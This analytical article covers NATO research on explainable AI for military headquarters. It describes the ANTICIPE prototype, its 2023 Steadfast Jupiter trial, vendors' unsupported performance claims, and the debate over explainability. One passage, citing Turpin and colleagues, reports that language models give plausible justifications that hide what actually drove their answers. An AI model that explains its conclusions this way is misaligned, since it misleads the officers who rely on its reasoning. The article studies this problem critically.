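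Researchers can test calibration without settling what trust is, by varying a system's reliability and seeing whether people accept its good outputs and reject its bad ones. This would show whether people rely on the system appropriately, but would not explain the cases where they don't. An operator may ignore good advice because she doubts the machine, because she is overconfident in her own judgement, or because her orders require her to check everything. More experience with the machine might help if the problem is doubt, but it would not change her orders.

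## What do commanders and their staffs need an AI system to explain?

Commanders and their staffs mainly need to see the evidence behind an AI system's result and where that evidence came from. In 2023, STO tested a prototype of this kind of system, called ANTICIPE, with a small staff during a large NATO exercise. STO's summaries contain no measurements of whether the prototype led to better decisions.

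### How a headquarters differs from an operator's station

In a headquarters, the person who reads an AI system's output is seldom the one who decides, whereas a vehicle operator usually reads the output, acts on it and sees the result within minutes. Desclaux and Prebot, in *Command and Control at the Autonomy and Cognitive Era*, describe how working groups and boards build up a decision through a regular schedule of meetings, the "battle rhythm". An analyst may note in her report that an AI system's result about a convoy is uncertain. If the next two summaries leave that out, the commander reads a firm statement that nobody meant to make. Every summary therefore has to include the reasons for a result and its uncertainty.

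Gilles Desclaux, a retired lieutenant general, advised the defence company Thales Raytheon Systems, and Baptiste Prebot was a doctoral student at ENSC, a French engineering school for cognitive science. They divide a headquarters' work into a slow process, which turns strategy into tasks, and a fast one, which gathers information about a fleeting target and chooses a response as quickly as possible. They want people to keep full control of the slow process but would give software more autonomy in the fast one, as long as it stays subordinate to the strategy.

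The explanation an officer needs depends on the decision. For a fleeting target, the officer needs to know what the target is and the system's confidence level. An officer planning next week's operations needs to know which assumptions a recommendation rests on, because she may have to defend it to a board whose members hold different assumptions.

Feedback is also slow and ambiguous. Suppose a system warns of an attack, the commander moves troops to the border and no attack comes. The warning may have been false, or the troops may have deterred the enemy. Someone who uses a mine detector every day can eventually count how often it was right, but a staff may see only a few attack warnings in a whole campaign and never learn which were sound. The staff has to judge the system's reasons for a warning because it has so little evidence of how accurate past warnings were.

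### How ANTICIPE works

ANTICIPE began in IST-157, an STO task group on human considerations for AI in command and control. ENSC, Thales Raytheon Systems and IBM France built the prototype. Desclaux and Prebot thought three headquarters processes would benefit most from AI: wargaming, assessing the results of operations, and tracking the commander's critical information requirements. They started with the information requirements because these direct what the staff collects and tie that collection to the commander's main decisions.

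A critical information requirement is something the commander must know to make a decision, check an assumption or protect something the force depends on. A commander has only a few at a time, and they change with the mission. Staff officers normally look for this information in reports, which becomes difficult when many things happen at once.

The prototype breaks each requirement down into triggers and cues. In *AI in support of complex decision-making*, Desclaux defines a trigger as an act, event or situation that may cause critical information to emerge. A cue is a weak signal that can look like background noise until someone links it to other information.

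His example uses a fictional crisis in which NATO has deployed to a country called Tytan, and the commander needs to know whether neighbouring Kamon or its proxies are preparing a major offensive. ANTICIPE would handle one piece of evidence as follows:

1. A soldier guiding an aircraft warns the pilot by radio that fighters from the Elkaim militia have shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.
2. The software picks out the warning and matches it to a cue, "Elkaim has" such missiles.
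3. The cue feeds a trigger, the behaviour of the militia, which in turn feeds the requirement about an offensive.
4. The staff can then restrict helicopter flights and prepare to station ground-attack aircraft over the area.

The scenario's ten requirements cover subjects including missile attacks, a humanitarian emergency and hostile information campaigns. The sources include intelligence products, radar tracks, data links, voice communications and news reports. The design includes points where people curate what the software finds.

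This structure provides an explanation for each ANTICIPE alert. An officer can follow the chain from the requirement back to the radio message and disagree with any link. In the early version, decision advice came from if-then rules based on doctrine and planning documents, which the officer could also read. Desclaux and Prebot also planned a software agent between the automation and its users, whose functions would include working agreements and transparency. They took the idea from NASA's research on teaming.

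The chain shows why an alert appeared, but only for alerts that did appear. One may be missing because the software misread a report, or because the enemy is doing something nobody wrote a cue for. In both cases the screen looks the same as it does when nothing is happening. To guard against this, a staff would need to see which reports the software could not match to anything, and someone would need time to read them.

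### Questioning a result

Desclaux's slides show the cues on several displays, including a "radar" view of an adversary's activity and a "seismograph" view of when cues appeared and how much weight they carried. A 2026 paper from the STO activity IST-210 proposes interactive visual analysis, in which users explore a result by changing what a display shows instead of reading a fixed explanation.

Suppose a duty officer sees the line for "offensive" jump on the seismograph after three reports that the militia has missiles. She selects the peak, opens the reports and finds that all three come from one radio message. The first is the message itself, the second is an intelligence summary that quoted it, and the third is a news item based on the summary. She groups them as one report, and the peak shrinks.

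An example with invented numbers shows the size of the correction. If the staff first put the chance of an offensive at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and such a report is three times as likely when an offensive is coming as when it is not, each independent report multiplies the odds by three. After *n* independent reports, the chance of an offensive is 3ⁿ/(3ⁿ + 9). A report that only repeats an earlier one should not change the odds.

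| Reports received | Chance of an offensive if the sources are independent | Chance if all repeat the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

A commander might reasonably move a brigade at 75% but, at 25%, only send a drone to look. The officer needed to know where the reports came from. A display that gave only a score and the names of the most important cues would not have helped her, because the cue was real and the software had read every report correctly.

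Interactive displays take time to use, and an officer who can regroup the evidence could keep regrouping it until it supports what she already believed. A record of her changes would let a colleague check them.

### The experiment at Steadfast Jupiter

The developers first hoped to test ANTICIPE in a NATO exercise at the end of 2019. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE), then gave 2020 as the date. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine delayed the test further, and a successor group, IST-192, ran it at Steadfast Jupiter in October 2023.

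According to the NCI Agency (2023), which provides NATO's communications and information systems, this computer-based exercise trained 24 headquarters at 27 locations and involved nearly 7,000 people. It simulated a response under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty to an attack on a member state. ANTICIPE had to pass every step of a security accreditation, which many research prototypes never attempt, before it could run in an exercise classified as NATO Secret.

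A "shadow" headquarters used the tool under the IST-192 team's supervision for the two weeks of the exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), a fact sheet from before the experiment, lists the two main aims as exploring how the tool affects decisions in complex situations and evaluating how it affects the way staff develop, monitor and assess information requirements. The IST-192 team also set out to study trust, situational awareness, workload, user experience and possible effects on a headquarters' organisation and battle rhythm.

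NATO STO's summary for 2023 reports that ANTICIPE rose from technology readiness level 4 to level 6. Level 4 roughly means that a technology works in a laboratory, and level 6 that a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. The summary describes the live performance as "not perfect", but calls the experiment a clear success because the team had overcome accreditation and integration problems and visiting generals and admirals took an interest. These are real engineering achievements, but they provide little evidence about the staff's decisions. The summary's named author, Hervé Le Guyader, worked at ENSC, which had helped to build the tool.

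In its summary for 2024, NATO STO went further, writing that the prototype showed how AI can improve the handling of information requirements and so speed up decisions. It added that the experiment had made it possible to analyse trust, workload and teaming. Neither summary gives figures for trust, workload, teaming or the increase in decision speed. The group's technical report followed in 2025.

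The manufacturer, Thales (2026), makes a much bolder claim in a brochure, writing that a reduced headquarters of 10 operators with ANTICIPE rivalled the 1,000-strong headquarters at Brunssum, one of NATO's main operational commands. The brochure gives no data and does not define "rivalled". Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* (2026), a summary of a report by French defence companies including Thales, repeats the comparison using a French grammatical form for unconfirmed statements.

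Even if the ten matched Brunssum in some respect, the two headquarters were hardly comparable. A large headquarters has to run logistics, give orders and answer to other commands, whereas a small shadow staff can concentrate on understanding the situation. To find out what the tool contributed, researchers would have needed a second staff of similar size and experience doing the same job without it. No such group appears in STO's summaries. Without one, good results could have come from the tool, from capable participants or from the research team's extra attention. Poor results would also have been hard to interpret, since the participants were learning new software during a demanding exercise.

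Thales also aims for the tool to cut the decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes, let the same staff handle 100 times as much information, and shorten operators' training by 30%. It plans to shorten the cycle by reducing manual work such as searching, combining information and preparing notes. Reducing this work could bring the cycle down to, say, ten minutes only if it now takes up at least 99.3% of the 24 hours. If it takes up half, a tool that did all of it instantly would still leave 12 hours of meetings, discussion and waiting. The objective therefore makes sense only for the information-handling part of a decision, or for a headquarters that has also cut most of its meetings.

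### When a language model writes the explanation

ANTICIPE's 2018 design relied on text analysis and explicit rules, but Thales now includes large language models among the system's technologies, along with a graph that stores facts and the links between them. Thales reports that language models in another of its products, the military image analysis system MINDS, cut the time needed to produce a report from 30 minutes to 10. That 20-minute saving would be lost if an analyst then had to spend as long checking the draft.

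STO held a specialists' meeting on generative AI, IST-HFM-225, in 2025. A staff that uses generative AI has to worry about false answers and also about inaccurate explanations of correct ones. When an officer asks a language model why it reached a conclusion, the model generates more text, which can be fluent and sensible without describing what produced the conclusion.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern.

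Similarly, suppose a planner in a headquarters gives the model the commander's guidance, which is based on the assumption that the enemy will attack in the north, and asks where the attack will come. The model answers "the north" and cites bridging equipment and fuel deliveries. Both facts may be correct, yet the answer may have come from the guidance. If the commander had assumed an attack in the south, the model might have cited other facts for that just as smoothly. The planner could test this by removing the guidance and asking again. She could also check the cited reports to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whatever led the model to it.

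An ANTICIPE alert that follows the links in a graph has less of this weakness, because the links produce the alert. The weakness returns if a language model creates the links or summarises them for the commander.

### Whether explainability should be a requirement

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that people overrate explainability. Many autonomous military systems contain no AI, or AI simple enough to explain easily. He thinks explanations of opaque systems mainly help the engineers who design and repair them, and are much less relevant to users in the field. Explanations may also do harm by giving users the impression that a system is unlikely to make mistakes. Wood considers good teaming between people and machines more important for responsible use, though he does not oppose explainable AI.

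In the report that Theatrum Belli summarises, French companies take the opposite position and treat explainability as a precondition for using AI. They write that problems with explanation and certification keep deep learning from reaching the highest level of technical readiness in defence. People can trace rule-based AI step by step, they say, but it copes badly with unforeseen situations, so they prefer to combine the two. Several of these companies sell such combinations and therefore have a commercial interest in requiring explainability, but they may still be right about the trade-off.

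Wood's argument works best for a system that can be tested many times. A gunner does not need to know how a missile's seeker recognises a ship if thousands of trials have shown when it succeeds and when it fails. A commander who asks an AI system whether Kamon is about to attack has no such trials. The situation may be new, and even afterwards it may be unclear whether the advice was good. She also has to justify her decision to superiors and allied governments, and the system's reliability is a poor justification if nobody can demonstrate it.

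This reply supports a narrower requirement than full explainability. The commander needs the sources, the assumptions and the main alternative interpretation, and her staff can examine all three without understanding how the neural network works. Engineers still need to understand the network when it repeatedly misreads a certain kind of report. Wood's warning about false reassurance still applies, because a neat chain of evidence can make a weak case look strong.

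### What headquarters use now

NATO headquarters already use AI that did not come from STO's research. Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations, uses a platform called Maven Smart System NATO, according to a challenge that NATO (2026) issued in April. The platform can combine live surveillance data, operational reports and other sources into a digital model of the situation on a map. In the challenge, NATO asks for deeper analysis and faster decisions. Combining sources makes the picture easier to read, but it can also hide that two symbols on the map are based on the same report.

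Other tools need less explanation. NATO Allied Command Transformation developed AI FELIX, a digital assistant, initially to help the staff who log, review and tag formal correspondence. A wrong tag can delay a letter, but a clerk can usually spot the mistake by reading the letter, so she has little need to know how the software chose the tag.

Officers and researchers from two NATO-accredited centres, one for command and control and one for air power, studied teaming at the level of command between strategy and individual battles. Their November 2025 paper, which NATO C2COE describes in a workshop account, deliberately offers practical considerations and suggestions rather than a blueprint for making teaming a basic part of command.

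Faster decision-making may make explanations harder to obtain. In *No Trust, No Command*, an August 2026 article, Luzeaux, an adviser to one of NATO's two strategic commanders, describes today's command as hierarchical, with planning steps done in sequence. Each handover between steps takes time, but it also gives someone a chance to ask where a conclusion came from. A headquarters that removes handovers to decide faster will have to give someone else the time and authority to ask.
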